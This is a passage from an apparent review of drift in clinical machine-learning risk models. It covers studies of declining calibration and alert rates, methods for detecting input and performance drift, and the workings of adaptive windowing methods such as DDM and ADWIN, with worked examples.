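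*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides stronger evidence of steady decline in live use. The study followed four systems in one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months without any change to their parameters. The systems predicted deterioration on the wards, sepsis, a diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and adverse outcomes after a scan. From validation to the period after the first six months of use, their AUROCs fell by 0.02 to 0.07, and their calibration slopes fell from about 1.0 to between 0.69 and 0.89.

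The calibration slope is the value of b, the multiplier in the recalibration formula, that would correct the predictions. A slope of 1 means the predicted risks are spread out by the right amount, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The deterioration model's slope fell to 0.71, so when the model predicted ten times the odds for one patient as for another, the real odds were only about five times as high. In the first six months, the model's AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its slope had already fallen to 0.88.

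Some of the initial fall may be regression to the mean, because hospitals deploy the models that did well in validation, and part of a good result can be luck. Luck does not explain why all four systems kept getting worse after the first six months. Successful treatment could explain some of this later decline, since a patient whom staff rescue after an alert looks like a false alarm in the data. But the imaging model lost the most AUROC, and it only displayed a risk estimate in the radiology software, which was probably less likely to prompt treatment than an alert.

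British models that predict death after heart surgery also declined slowly. They were trained on patients from 2012 to 2016 and tested on those from 2017 to 2019. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* reports that every model got worse on a combined performance measure. *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews* describes this measure as the geometric mean of five others, including AUROC, a calibration score and the Brier score. A fall in this measure therefore does not show whether the models ranked patients less well or only misjudged their risks.

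### Models that kept their ranking

The most detailed evidence for stability comes from two German hospitals. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) used 189,775 cases from a community hospital in Nürtingen and 180,976 from a heart and diabetes center in Bad Oeynhausen. Each hospital had its own models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function). The researchers, several of whom work for the hospital software company Dedalus, trained the community hospital's models on records from 2009 to 2017 and tested them on each year from 2018 to 2021. They trained the heart center's models on records from 2017 and 2018 and tested them on records from 2019 to 2021.

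None of the six models had a significant difference in AUROC between any two years, even during the pandemic. For sepsis, AUROC went from 0.963 to 0.956 at the community hospital and from 0.974 to 0.984 at the heart center. Small declines are still possible, since the AUROC for delirium fell by about 0.01 at both hospitals between the first and last test years.

The predicted risks were less stable. At the community hospital, the calibration curves for sepsis and delirium shifted, mainly among patients with high predicted risks. The heart center's sepsis curve shifted slightly, and both kidney models stayed well calibrated.

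Alert rates changed more noticeably. At the community hospital, the sepsis model flagged 11.9% of cases in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although the incidence of sepsis was 1.7% in both years. Alerts for delirium and kidney injury also became more common there. At the heart center, the alert rates for all three conditions stayed roughly the same.

The extra false alarms may be partly due to the community hospital recording more observations per patient each year. The study links the two, but the heart center's records also grew, with no such effect on its alerts.

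The study concludes that the models remained equally useful, on the basis of their net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1−t).

TP is the number of correctly flagged patients, FP the number of false alarms, N the number of patients and t the risk threshold for an alert. The community hospital's threshold for sepsis was 2.67%, so each false alarm counts for 0.027 of a correct alert. At that weight, 53 more false alarms per 1,000 patients lower net benefit about as much as missing 1.5 cases of sepsis. The researchers found no significant change in net benefit, but a 45% increase in alerts would barely change a measure that gives false alarms so little weight. The nurses who have to respond to false alarms might weigh them differently.

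A much larger study, from the US Veterans Health Administration, also found that AUROC stayed stable while predictions became less accurate for the people flagged. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a score that estimates the chance of hospital admission or death within 90 days. The study recalculated scores from 2016 to 2020 for 7.2 million veterans and used outcomes through 2021. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, precision fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The rise in the false positive rate corresponded to 18,288 more people wrongly flagged, about 4% of all false positives in the final year.

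Most of that loss of precision came from a fall in the outcome's prevalence, from 3.8% of veterans in the first year to 3.0% in the last. The score is a percentile, so the agency flags the same share of veterans however many become ill. In both years, the flagged group included about 48% of those who later had the outcome. With 10% of veterans flagged, the fall in prevalence alone takes precision from about 18.2% to 14.4%. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift before the pandemic, though they did find that the model's risk estimates were miscalibrated for the patients it rated highest.

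The same contrast appears in early research. *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) screened 4,457 publications and found only 15 clinical studies that had tried to counter drift. All 11 that measured calibration reported that it got worse, compared with three of the 12 that measured discrimination. Those three all used data from Beth Israel Deaconess, where the 2008 change of record software disrupted the models' inputs. The review included only studies that tested a remedy, and researchers are more likely to test one on a model that needs it, so the 11 out of 11 probably overstates how common calibration drift is.

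Newer reviews have not settled how much clinical models degrade. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) illustrates calibration drift with seven kidney injury models that kept their discrimination over nine years while their calibration declined. The follow-up is long but covers only one condition.

### Why the findings differ

The disagreement comes partly from the choice of measure. The veterans' score and all six German models would look stable if judged only by AUROC, but precision or alert rates would show a problem with the veterans' score and at the community hospital.

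The length and timing of the follow-up matter too. A two-month test during a pandemic measures the effect of a shock, so converting its result into a yearly rate of decay would be misleading. Shocks can also be temporary. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) found that lactate and albumin results differed significantly from the training data in 2021 but no longer did in 2023. The veterans' score showed little drift for two years before the pandemic changed both its inputs and the outcome rate, so someone who evaluated it in 2018 would have had little reason to expect a problem.

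The German kidney models may have stayed calibrated when others did not because of how their outcome was labeled. Their labels came from a fixed rule based on laboratory values, while the labels for sepsis and delirium came from discharge codes. The researchers suspected that changes in coding caused the calibration shifts. They had already tried reducing the size of the kidney dataset and the incidence of kidney injury, and neither produced a shift. They also discarded the heart center's records from before 2017, partly because staff had recognized delirium less often in those years. This made the labels more consistent, but it also removed a real change that a deployed model could face.

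Testing on old records can make a model look more stable than it would be in live use. Discharge codes do not show when sepsis began, so the German researchers evaluated each prediction at the end of the patient's stay, with the whole record available. Recognizing sepsis at that point is easier than predicting it on the first day, when many tests are still pending. In Kopanitsa's live systems, more inputs were missing over time, especially recent vital signs and the results of unfinished laboratory tests. Many of these values would have been present in completed records. The missing inputs were more closely associated with worsening calibration than changes in the patients' demographics were.

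An intensive care model at the University Hospital of Bern seems to have lowered its risk estimates when patients had no recent lactate test. Noori and colleagues looked at patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, and found that the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since their last test grew from under 2 hours to over 22. The model's developers had tested for this effect on old data and found it to be minor, but they had left out periods with missing lactate or blood pressure measurements. The weakness did not arise from drift, but it would make the model vulnerable to any change in how often staff order the test.

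A falling AUROC may mean that the model is out of date, or that the latest patients are harder for any model to predict. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), which studies suicide risk, distinguishes these explanations by comparing an old model with one trained on data from the same year as the test patients. Most of the studies above have no such comparison.

A change in the inputs, such as the time since the last visit in the Western Australian emergency data, does not necessarily mean that a model has become less accurate. Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, used glucose monitor readings rather than hospital records to predict low blood sugar within the next hour. They had about six months of readings from each of 225 adults with type 1 diabetes, and imitated drift by sorting the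 test data into patterns, such as generally high or highly variable glucose. After they adjusted for sample size, the highly variable readings differed most from the training data. Yet the model's AUROC stayed about the same on those readings, and its sensitivity and average precision improved. Sudden drops in blood sugar seem to have been easier to predict than slow ones. On consistently low readings, the model gave too many false warnings. The study did not follow anyone for years, so it cannot show how fast such a model degrades.

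These results give some support to the claim that predicted risks and alert rates often become unreliable while models still rank patients about as well as before, though the evidence comes from a small number of hospitals and from researchers who were usually looking for drift. The results don't support the claim that most clinical models lose much of their ability to rank patients within a few years.

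### Lost accuracy and harm to patients

Very little of this evidence covers patient outcomes. Kopanitsa deliberately excluded them. Kolla and colleagues examined a quality measure, the share of high-risk veterans who had a palliative care visit. Among the high-risk veterans who had a visit, the proportion who were not admitted and did not die within 90 days rose from 61.2% with the 2018 scores to 69.1% with the 2020 scores. The measure had therefore become a less reliable guide to the care of very sick people, though the veterans may still have benefited from the visits.

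*From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026) simulated intensive care staffing based on predicted risks. Multiplying every predicted risk by 0.7 increased the average staff shortage by 83%. Multiplying them by 1.3 reduced the shortage by 13% but raised costs by 24%. This suggests that underestimating risk was the more dangerous error in this setting, though the simulation did not estimate how many patients a shortage would harm.

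*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports that alerts from one sepsis model more than doubled during the pandemic and the hospital shut it down. Extra alerts take up staff time and could delay care for other patients. Turning a model off could also cause harm if it had been helping patients, as the deterioration alerts at Stanford seem to have done. The alert count does not show which of these effects was larger.

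To estimate the harm from drift, researchers would need to know how much patients gain when staff act on a prediction, and how much of that gain is lost as the predictions get worse. Even for missed appointments, which are easy to count, the size of the initial gain is uncertain. Flagel cites three trials in which phone calls to patients with a high predicted risk cut missed appointments, with a median relative risk of 0.61. No study had directly compared these targeted reminders with untargeted ones, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the model's predictions and how much from the calls themselves.

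## How can a hospital detect drift before outcomes are known?

The most direct way to check a deployed model is to compare its predictions with patients' outcomes, but the results come late because of label delay and because most clinical outcomes are rare. Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 patients a month for the risk of death within 90 days, and the model correctly predicts 30 deaths. On January 1 the true risk rises by a fifth, to 36 deaths per 1,000. The outcomes of January's patients are complete only around May 1, and chance alone could produce about six extra deaths in a month. It takes about four months of patients for the excess to reach two standard deviations. Their outcomes are complete at the end of July, by which time the hospital has used the outdated model on about 7,000 people.

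*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measured this effect with mental health data, where the outcome was whether a person eventually sought treatment. The simulated clinic scored 300 people a day while the data drifted in 20 steps over about 33 days. A monitor raised an alarm when observed precision dropped by more than 5%. The alarm came several steps late when labels were delayed by a week, and it never came when they were delayed by a month, though a longer simulation would presumably have triggered it.

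A model's inputs are available as soon as it makes a prediction, so a hospital can compare them with older inputs without waiting for outcomes. Noori and colleagues describe a case at Clalit Health Services in Israel, which uses a model with 48 inputs to predict hospital admission over the next year. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitor detected a shift in patients' latest results for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that can indicate tissue damage. A new testing kit, introduced in March, had caused the shift. The outcomes of patients scored that March were not complete until March 2024.

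The shift had little effect on the model's risk estimates. Noori and colleagues reran the model with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the two estimates differed by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one percentage point for about 1%.

### Comparing inputs one at a time

The population stability index (PSI), which is popular in credit scoring, measures how far the distribution of one input has moved. It divides the input's values into bins and compares the share of records in each:

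PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e),

where e is the expected share, from the old records, and a is the actual share, from the new ones. Both factors have the same sign, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another.

Take the time since a patient's last visit, in three bins: under a month, one to six months, and longer. In the training data, 50%, 30% and 20% of patients fall into these bins. A year later the shares are 35%, 30% and 35%. Then

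PSI = (−0.15) × ln(0.35/0.50) + 0 + 0.15 × ln(0.35/0.20) = 0.0535 + 0 + 0.0839 ≈ 0.14.

By the usual thresholds, a population stability index below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means moderate change, and above 0.25 means substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the same cutoffs but calls the middle band a "small change".

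The thresholds are rough because the PSI depends on how the data are binned. If the hospital merged the second and third bins, the shares would move from 50/50 to 35/65 and the PSI would be 0.09, which counts as little change. The PSI is also infinite if a category appears in only one of the two periods, as a new laboratory code would.

The meaning of a PSI value also depends on the number of patients, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* notes. Two random samples from an unchanged population differ by chance, and their average PSI is roughly (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m), for k bins and samples of n and m patients. With ten bins and 100 patients in each sample, that average is 0.18, so a small clinic could see a "moderate" shift in most months when nothing had changed. With 100,000 patients in each sample, the average is 0.00018, so a PSI of 0.01 would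 be strong evidence of a real change, even though the change would be too small to matter.

The Jensen–Shannon distance, used in the *dashi* software by Fernández-Narro and colleagues, avoids some of these problems. It compares each distribution with the average of the two. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it stays finite when a new category appears. For the visit example, it is about 0.16. But neither measure can show why the distribution changed.

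### Comparing whole records

Checking each input separately can miss a change in how inputs combine. For example, if fast heart rates and low blood pressures used to occur in different patients and now occur in the same ones, the distribution of each input may be unchanged.

A hospital can compare whole records by training a classifier to distinguish old ones from new ones, using some of the records for training and the rest for testing. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the classifier cannot distinguish the two periods, and a higher value means that they differ. The inputs it relies on most suggest what has changed, but this clue may be trivial. In the Boston intensive care data, a classifier could have separated the two record systems perfectly by the item number for heart rate, without learning anything about the patients.

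Reconstruction error is another possible signal. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. After training on old records, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones less accurately, so a rise in its average error suggests a shift. But if a ward stopped admitting unusual patients, the error might fall even though the mix of patients had changed.

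A third approach is a two-sample test, which estimates how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise by chance. Such tests lose power when there are many inputs, so researchers often first reduce each record to a shorter list of numbers. These can be the model's own outputs or the internal features of a neural network. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares how similar the records are within and between periods:

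MMD² = average similarity of old pairs + average similarity of new pairs − 2 × average similarity of mixed pairs.

If nothing has changed, new records resemble old ones as much as they resemble each other, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero. To test whether a larger value could be due to chance, the software repeatedly shuffles the labels "old" and "new" and recalculates the MMD. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the one from the original labels.

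### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested this kind of monitoring on the records of 143,049 general medicine patients at seven Toronto hospitals, from 2010 to August 2020. Their model, a neural network for time series, used 91 inputs to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They tried several detectors on artificial shifts and chose maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), applied to a model's outputs.

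The detector found no shift between men and women, but it found shifts between age groups, between types of hospital, and for patients who came from nursing homes or other acute care hospitals. Models transferred well from academic to community hospitals, but not from community to academic hospitals, where the AUROC for patients aged 65 or older fell by 0.05.

The laboratory results are more relevant to drift over time. Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test in February 2015, and the detector found no shift. At another hospital, it found shifts when staff ordered fewer tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and for D-dimer, which helps rule out blood clots. (One change dates from 2015 and the other from 2018, but the paper is inconsistent about which came first.) Here, a change in how often staff ordered a test was easier to detect than a change in the test itself.

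After both of these changes, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. It also fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases after the D-dimer change. These are large losses, but some of the groups were probably small. The study's error estimates come from training the model five times with different random starting values, so they may understate the uncertainty from having few patients. Something else at the hospital may also have changed around the same time.

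Whether a detector finds a shift can depend on the time window used. When Subasri and colleagues compared the COVID-19 pandemic period as a whole with earlier records, the detector found no shift, but when they moved a 14-day window forward one day at a time, it found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

Finally, they replayed the records from March 2019 to August 2020 and updated the model whenever the detector raised an alarm. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals or leaving the model locked. The reported gain in AUROC over the locked model during the pandemic is 0.44, which is hard to believe. Even if the updated model had been perfect, the locked one would have had an AUROC of at most 0.56, barely above chance, and the same type of model had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main disease groups. That updating helped is more credible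 than the size of the gain. Because this was a replay, no clinician acted on the updated predictions.

The detector cannot tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, although the study's title refers to harmful shifts. The researchers established the harm afterwards by comparing predictions with deaths.

### Does input drift give early warning?

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues asked whether shifts in the data can predict changes in a model's performance in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (2025). They used 239,246 admissions in MIMIC-IV from 2008 to 2019, with 61 inputs such as age and broad groups of diagnoses and procedures. They measured how much the inputs differed between each pair of years and grouped the years into two clusters of similar data. Separately, they trained a model on each year's data to predict death in hospital, tested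 each model on all 12 years, and clustered the years by performance.

Grouping the years by their data gave nearly the same clusters as grouping them by model performance. The data split into 2008–2014 and 2015–2019, and recall, one of the performance measures, split into 2008–2013 and 2014–2019. Both splits fall around the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10, and models did best on years from the same side of the switch as their training data. The match between the clusters was statistically significant for almost every performance measure.

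This is weaker evidence of early warning than the title suggests. The researchers clustered all 12 years in hindsight, so they did not test whether a shift in the inputs would have come before a fall in performance. The significance test treats the years as independent, but neighboring years usually resemble each other. Any two measures that each changed once in the middle of the decade would match about as well. The admission years are also uncertain by up to a year because the database disguises its dates, although the main findings held when the researchers used three-year groups. A hospital would also have known the date of the ICD-10 switch in advance.

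Duckworth and colleagues' study of an emergency department in Southampton comes closer to providing an early warning. They tracked their admission model week by week. In the first weeks of March 2020, its AUROC had not clearly fallen, even though the mix of patients had already changed. They also tracked SHAP values, which measure how much each input moved a prediction. These can be calculated from the model and its inputs before outcomes are known.

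From the start of the pandemic, patients' breathing rate, how they arrived, and the main reason for their triage category accounted for more of the predictions, while their complaint and number of other illnesses accounted for less. Breathing rate and the triage reason returned toward their earlier importance after April, but how patients arrived stayed more important, probably because fewer people were walking in. These shifts show staff which inputs to check. However, the model had not changed, so the SHAP values show which inputs it was using, not whether it was still right to use them. Breathing rate had also become more important in December 2019, possibly because of influenza, so an alarm based on it might go off every winter.

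Performance figures can fail to show a shift in imaging data. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, monitored a model that looks for 14 findings in chest X-rays from hospitals in Mississauga, Ontario. Its average AUROC stayed almost level through the first wave of COVID-19. An MMD test on the model's outputs and an autoencoder's features detected the change, after some delay. The stable AUROC could still have been correct, since the model may have kept recognizing the 14 findings, but staff would want to know that patients with a new disease were arriving.

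### Harmless drift and invisible drift

The main objection to monitoring inputs is that it can raise false alarms and miss real declines in accuracy. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a model on tissue images from two new sites. Both sets of images differed greatly from the original ones, but the model became much less accurate at only one site. Differences in scanners or stains can change every image without moving many of them closer to the boundary between two diagnoses.

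Concept drift is the more dangerous case, because the inputs and the model's outputs can both look exactly as before. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this with loan data. When the researchers changed only the outcomes, the population stability index (PSI) and every other measure that did not use outcomes stayed the same in all ten test periods. This follows from the mathematics, so it applies equally to hospitals, and a better detector of input drift would not help.

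A new treatment often leaves some trace in prescriptions or test orders, so pure concept drift may be uncommon. But the trace can be too faint to trigger an alarm. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, the model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the monitors that worked without outcome data gave a reliable signal.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, respond by separating two questions that hospitals often treat as one. The first is whether the data have changed, and the null hypothesis is that the old and new distributions are the same. The second is whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount, τ. Its null hypothesis is

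M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ,

where M₀ is the model's performance before deployment and M₁ is its performance now. Each test has a known error rate, and the hospital sets τ in advance according to what would matter clinically. By this standard, Clalit's new testing kit would fail the first test and probably pass the second.

In the scheme of Dolin and colleagues, a detected change in the data leads to a second test, which measures performance. This test still needs outcomes, but not for every patient. Staff can review the charts of a limited number of patients, or use an earlier outcome as a substitute, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. However, the relationship between the substitute and the original outcome can also change over time. And if a hospital used only input tests in the first stage, a pure concept drift would never trigger the second. It is safer to also check outcomes for a random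 sample of patients on a fixed schedule, even if the inputs haven't changed.

Input monitoring is useful even then, because it can show that the reviewed sample no longer represents the patients. In an example adapted from Kore and colleagues, a model gives false alarms for 8% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital tolerates 10% overall. A monthly review of 90 men and 10 women gives an estimate of 9.2%. If women become 90% of patients and the hospital keeps reviewing the same mix, the estimate stays at 9.2% while the true rate is 18.8%.

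How the hospital averages performance over time also affects how soon it notices a problem. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful when the model's average error since deployment exceeds its original error by more than a tolerance. Suppose the original error is 10% and the tolerance is two percentage points. If the error stays at 10% for a year and then jumps to 15%, the average since deployment takes more than eight months to pass 12%, even if outcomes are known immediately. An average over only recent records would pass 12% sooner but would include fewer patients.

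### False alarms from repeated tests

A monitor that tests many inputs will raise false alarms even if each test is sound. At the common threshold of p < 0.05, each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. If Clalit tested its 48 inputs this way, it would expect 2.4 false alarms per round. If the inputs were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or about 91%. Testing groups of patients separately, as a hospital must do to find local failures, multiplies the expected number of false alarms.

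Repeating a test over time has the same effect. One test a day at that threshold gives about 18 false alarms a year, and a threshold of 0.01 gives about four. With a 14-day window that moves forward daily, as in Toronto, successive tests share 13 days of patients, so false alarms tend to fall on consecutive days and can look like a lasting change.

The simplest correction when running many tests is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 48 inputs, the threshold becomes about 0.001, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a round below 5% but makes real shifts harder to detect. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that instead limit the expected share of alarms that are false, and that remain valid as new tests are added. A hospital that can investigate ten alarms a year might accept a false alarm among them in order to detect more real shifts.

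Stricter thresholds matter most at hospitals with few patients. In simulations by Kore and colleagues, the test never came close to detecting an increase in male patients with samples of 500 X-rays. With 4,000 it did so only once the extra men made up 40% of the new sample. Sensitivity also varied by age. An extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took an extra 30%. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 images, and its monitor could miss a change among older patients for even longer.

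*KAISEN* (2026), which describes a monitor for clinical risk models, reports both the delay before a real change triggers an alarm and the average time between false alarms. A weekly test with a threshold of 0.01 gives a false alarm about once every 100 weeks. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 makes that about once every 1,000 weeks, but this is an improvement only if the monitor still detects a harmful shift soon enough for staff to act.

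## How does adaptive windowing work?

Whoever sets up a monitor must choose its window, the number of recent patients whose results it averages. Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 patients a month, and its model is wrong for 10% of them. An average over the last 100 patients has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so about a third of the time it will fall below 7% or above 13% even though the true error rate hasn't changed. An average over the last 2,500 has a standard error of 0.6 points. But if the true error rate jumps to 15%, the longer average takes two and a half months to catch up fully, while the shorter one takes about three days.

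If the drift is steady, there is a best length. When the error rate changes by g with each new patient, an average over W patients lags behind the present by about gW/2. Its variance is v/W, where v is p(1 − p) for an error rate of p. Together these give

expected squared error = (gW/2)² + v/W,

which is smallest when W = (2v/g²)^(1/3). If the hospital's error rate rises by one percentage point a month, the best window is about 1,200 patients, or five weeks. If it rises ten times more slowly, the best window is about 5,600 patients, which is less than five times as long. In practice nobody knows g in advance, and it does not stay the same.

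The trade-off also applies to the records used for training. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for hospitalized COVID-19 patients that learn from a sliding window of 2,000 patients. The researchers used sample-size formulas to help choose that length, because a shorter window might hold too few patients to fit a model and a longer one might lag behind the pandemic. According to Physician's Weekly, the study covered 34,912 patients between March 2020 and May 2022 and moved the window forward 500 patients at a time. The window spanned about six weeks on average. The models ranked patients well and stayed calibrated through successive waves.

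When nothing is drifting, updating on recent records only adds noise. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that, in simulations with a constant event rate, updated models were less well calibrated than one that was not updated. Recalibration is less affected because it estimates only one or two numbers. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration depended less on window length than the other strategies did.

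### The Drift Detection Method

One way to avoid choosing a window is to average over everything since the last known change. The Drift Detection Method, which Gama and colleagues proposed in 2004, does this. MOA's *Dealing with Change*, a chapter in a book about free software for learning from continuous data, sets out the rule. After t patients, the monitor calculates the model's error rate, p, and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/t). It also stores the lowest error rate so far, p_min, with the standard error at that point, s_min. It then checks two thresholds:

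warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min

change: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min.

After a warning, the software starts to save new records. If the error rate then reaches the threshold for a change, the software discards the model and trains another on the saved records.

Suppose the error rate has been 10% for 1,000 patients and then jumps to 20%. Ignoring random fluctuations, the warning comes after about 106 more patients and the alarm after about 240. The new model therefore has only about 130 patients to learn from, far too few for most clinical models.

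The method also detects change more slowly the longer a model has worked well, because a long good record dilutes the new errors. After 100,000 stable patients, the same jump would take about 1,900 patients to detect instead of 240.

### ADWIN, step by step

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed a window that changes its own length. Their algorithm, ADWIN, works as follows:

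1. When a patient's outcome arrives, add a 1 to the window if the model was wrong and a 0 if it was right.
2. Split the window into an older part and a newer part, at every possible point in turn, and compare the average errors of the two parts.
3. If the averages at any split differ by more than a bound, ε, drop the oldest records and test again.
4. If no split exceeds the bound, keep everything, so that the window has grown by one patient.

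The window is the longest stretch of recent records with no clear change in the average error. It grows while the model's performance is stable and shrinks after a change. ADWIN gives an alarm, an up-to-date estimate of the error rate and a set of recent records, all from one calculation.

The bound is

ε = √( (1/2m) × ln(4n/δ) ), with m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) and n = n₀ + n₁.

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of patients in the older and newer parts, and δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. For two halves of 500 patients and a δ of 0.002, m is 250 and

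ε = √( ln(4 × 1,000 / 0.002) / 500 ) = √(14.5 / 500) = 0.17.

The error rate must therefore move by about 17 percentage points, for example from 10% to 27%, before ADWIN drops the older half.

That figure is large partly because the method tests every split. The n inside the logarithm comes from dividing δ by the number of possible splits, the same correction a hospital would use when testing 48 inputs at once. A single test at the midpoint would need a change of only 12 points, but someone would have to know that the change happened there.

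The value of m can never exceed the size of the smaller part. With 50,000 older patients and 500 new ones, m is 495, almost twice its value when both parts have 500. A long stable history therefore helps ADWIN, up to a point, whereas it slows the Drift Detection Method. If the history is too short, ADWIN may never detect a change. For example, if the error rate jumps from 10% to 15% after only 2,000 patients, the difference stays below the bound however many patients follow, because the older average is too uncertain. ADWIN then raises an alarm only if chance exaggerates the difference, although the window's average still approaches 15% as new patients outnumber the old ones.

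Testing every split of a long window is slow, so the software groups older records into larger and larger buckets and tests only the splits between buckets. According to MOA, memory and computing time then grow only with the logarithm of the window's length. The saving matters for a stream of millions of emails, but a hospital that scores 1,000 patients a month could probably test every split.

The limit on false alarms applies to each step separately. With δ at 0.002 and 1,000 patients a month, it would allow up to two false alarms a month. The actual number should be much lower because the bound is conservative.

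The mathematics also assumes that the errors are independent, which MOA calls dubious or plainly false for many streams. The deterioration index at Stanford recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so about 1,000 scores could come from one patient's ten-day stay. If ADWIN counted each score as a new patient, one unusual patient could set off an alarm. A hospital could reduce this problem by entering one result per stay.

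### Small changes and rare outcomes

The simple bound is cautious because it allows for the most variable case, an error rate of 50%. Errors that happen to 2% of patients vary much less. Another version of ADWIN's bound uses their observed variance, σ²:

ε = √( (2/m) × σ² × ln(2n/δ) ) + (2/3m) × ln(2n/δ).

The second term helps prevent false alarms in small windows. The table shows roughly how many patients ADWIN needs on each side of a change to detect it, assuming that δ is 0.002 and the observed rates equal the true rates.

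| Change in error rate | Simple bound | Variance-based bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| 10% to 15% | 6,900 | 3,600 |
| 2% to 4% | 48,000 | 6,800 |

Using the variance helps most when errors are rare, but detecting a change still takes many patients. A hospital with 1,000 patients a month would wait almost seven months to confirm that a 2% error rate had doubled, compared with four years under the simple bound. A longer history shortens the wait. With 50,000 patients from before the change, about 3,100 new ones would be enough.

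With only 500 patients on each side of the split, the error rate would have to rise from 2% to about 15% before even the variance-based bound detected the change. ADWIN removes the need to guess a window length, but it can't detect a change without enough evidence in the patients' outcomes.

### Calibration as the signal

Counting right and wrong predictions suits a spam filter better than a clinical risk model. If a model estimates a patient's risk at 20% and the patient stays well, the prediction wasn't wrong. And when 2% of patients die, a model that predicts everyone will survive has an error rate of only 2%.

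Davis's doctoral dissertation, *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019), adapts adaptive windowing to calibration. The system uses a dynamic calibration curve, which gives the current observed risk for each level of predicted risk and shifts slightly with each new outcome. The distance between a patient's predicted risk and the curve is the estimated miscalibration for that patient. An adaptive window monitors these distances instead of errors.

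In a simplified example, the curve starts out perfectly calibrated, so a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to an observed risk of 20%. After each outcome, the software shifts the curve's log-odds by 0.01 times the difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the curve's current value. If a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has no event, the log-odds fall by 0.002 and the curve moves from 20% to 19.97%. If the true risk of such patients has dropped to 12%, the curve reaches about 16% after 500 of them. The estimated miscalibration is then four percentage points, half its true value. Larger steps would reduce this lag but make the curve noisier, as a shorter window would.

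When miscalibration rises clearly, the system raises an alarm and returns the recent part of the window as data for an update. With an alarm alone, hospital staff would have to guess how far back the new training data should reach. A separate test in the dissertation helps choose between recalibration and a full refit.

In simulations and case studies, the system detected calibration drift accurately. In the simulations, its windows consisted mostly of patients from after the drift had begun. The simulations are the better test of where the window starts, because in real records nobody knows exactly when a drift began.

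The window may still include some patients from before the change. If the true risk fell from 20% to 12% but a fifth of the patients in the window came from before the change, the average risk in the window would be 13.6%, and a model recalibrated on it would still overestimate risk. The window may also be too small for retraining. Refitting a model with dozens of inputs can require more patients than detecting a change, so a hospital may have to recalibrate first and wait for more records before it retrains.

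### Tests on hospital and synthetic records

In *Is My Model Up-to-date?*, Avci and Pozzi tested a related method on blood examinations from 8,642 patients at a hospital in São Paulo, 2,017 of whom tested positive for COVID-19. The model predicted whether a patient's test would be positive. The researchers trained it on records from February 25 to March 25, 2020, and tested it on later records up to August 11.

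One system used two neural networks. One made the predictions while the other learned from recent records in the background. Whenever the AUROC of the working network fell from one period to the next, the other network replaced it. This method differs from adaptive windowing (ADWIN) because it compares successive periods instead of testing every split of a window of data. The method also makes no allowance for chance, so an ordinary fluctuation could trigger a replacement.

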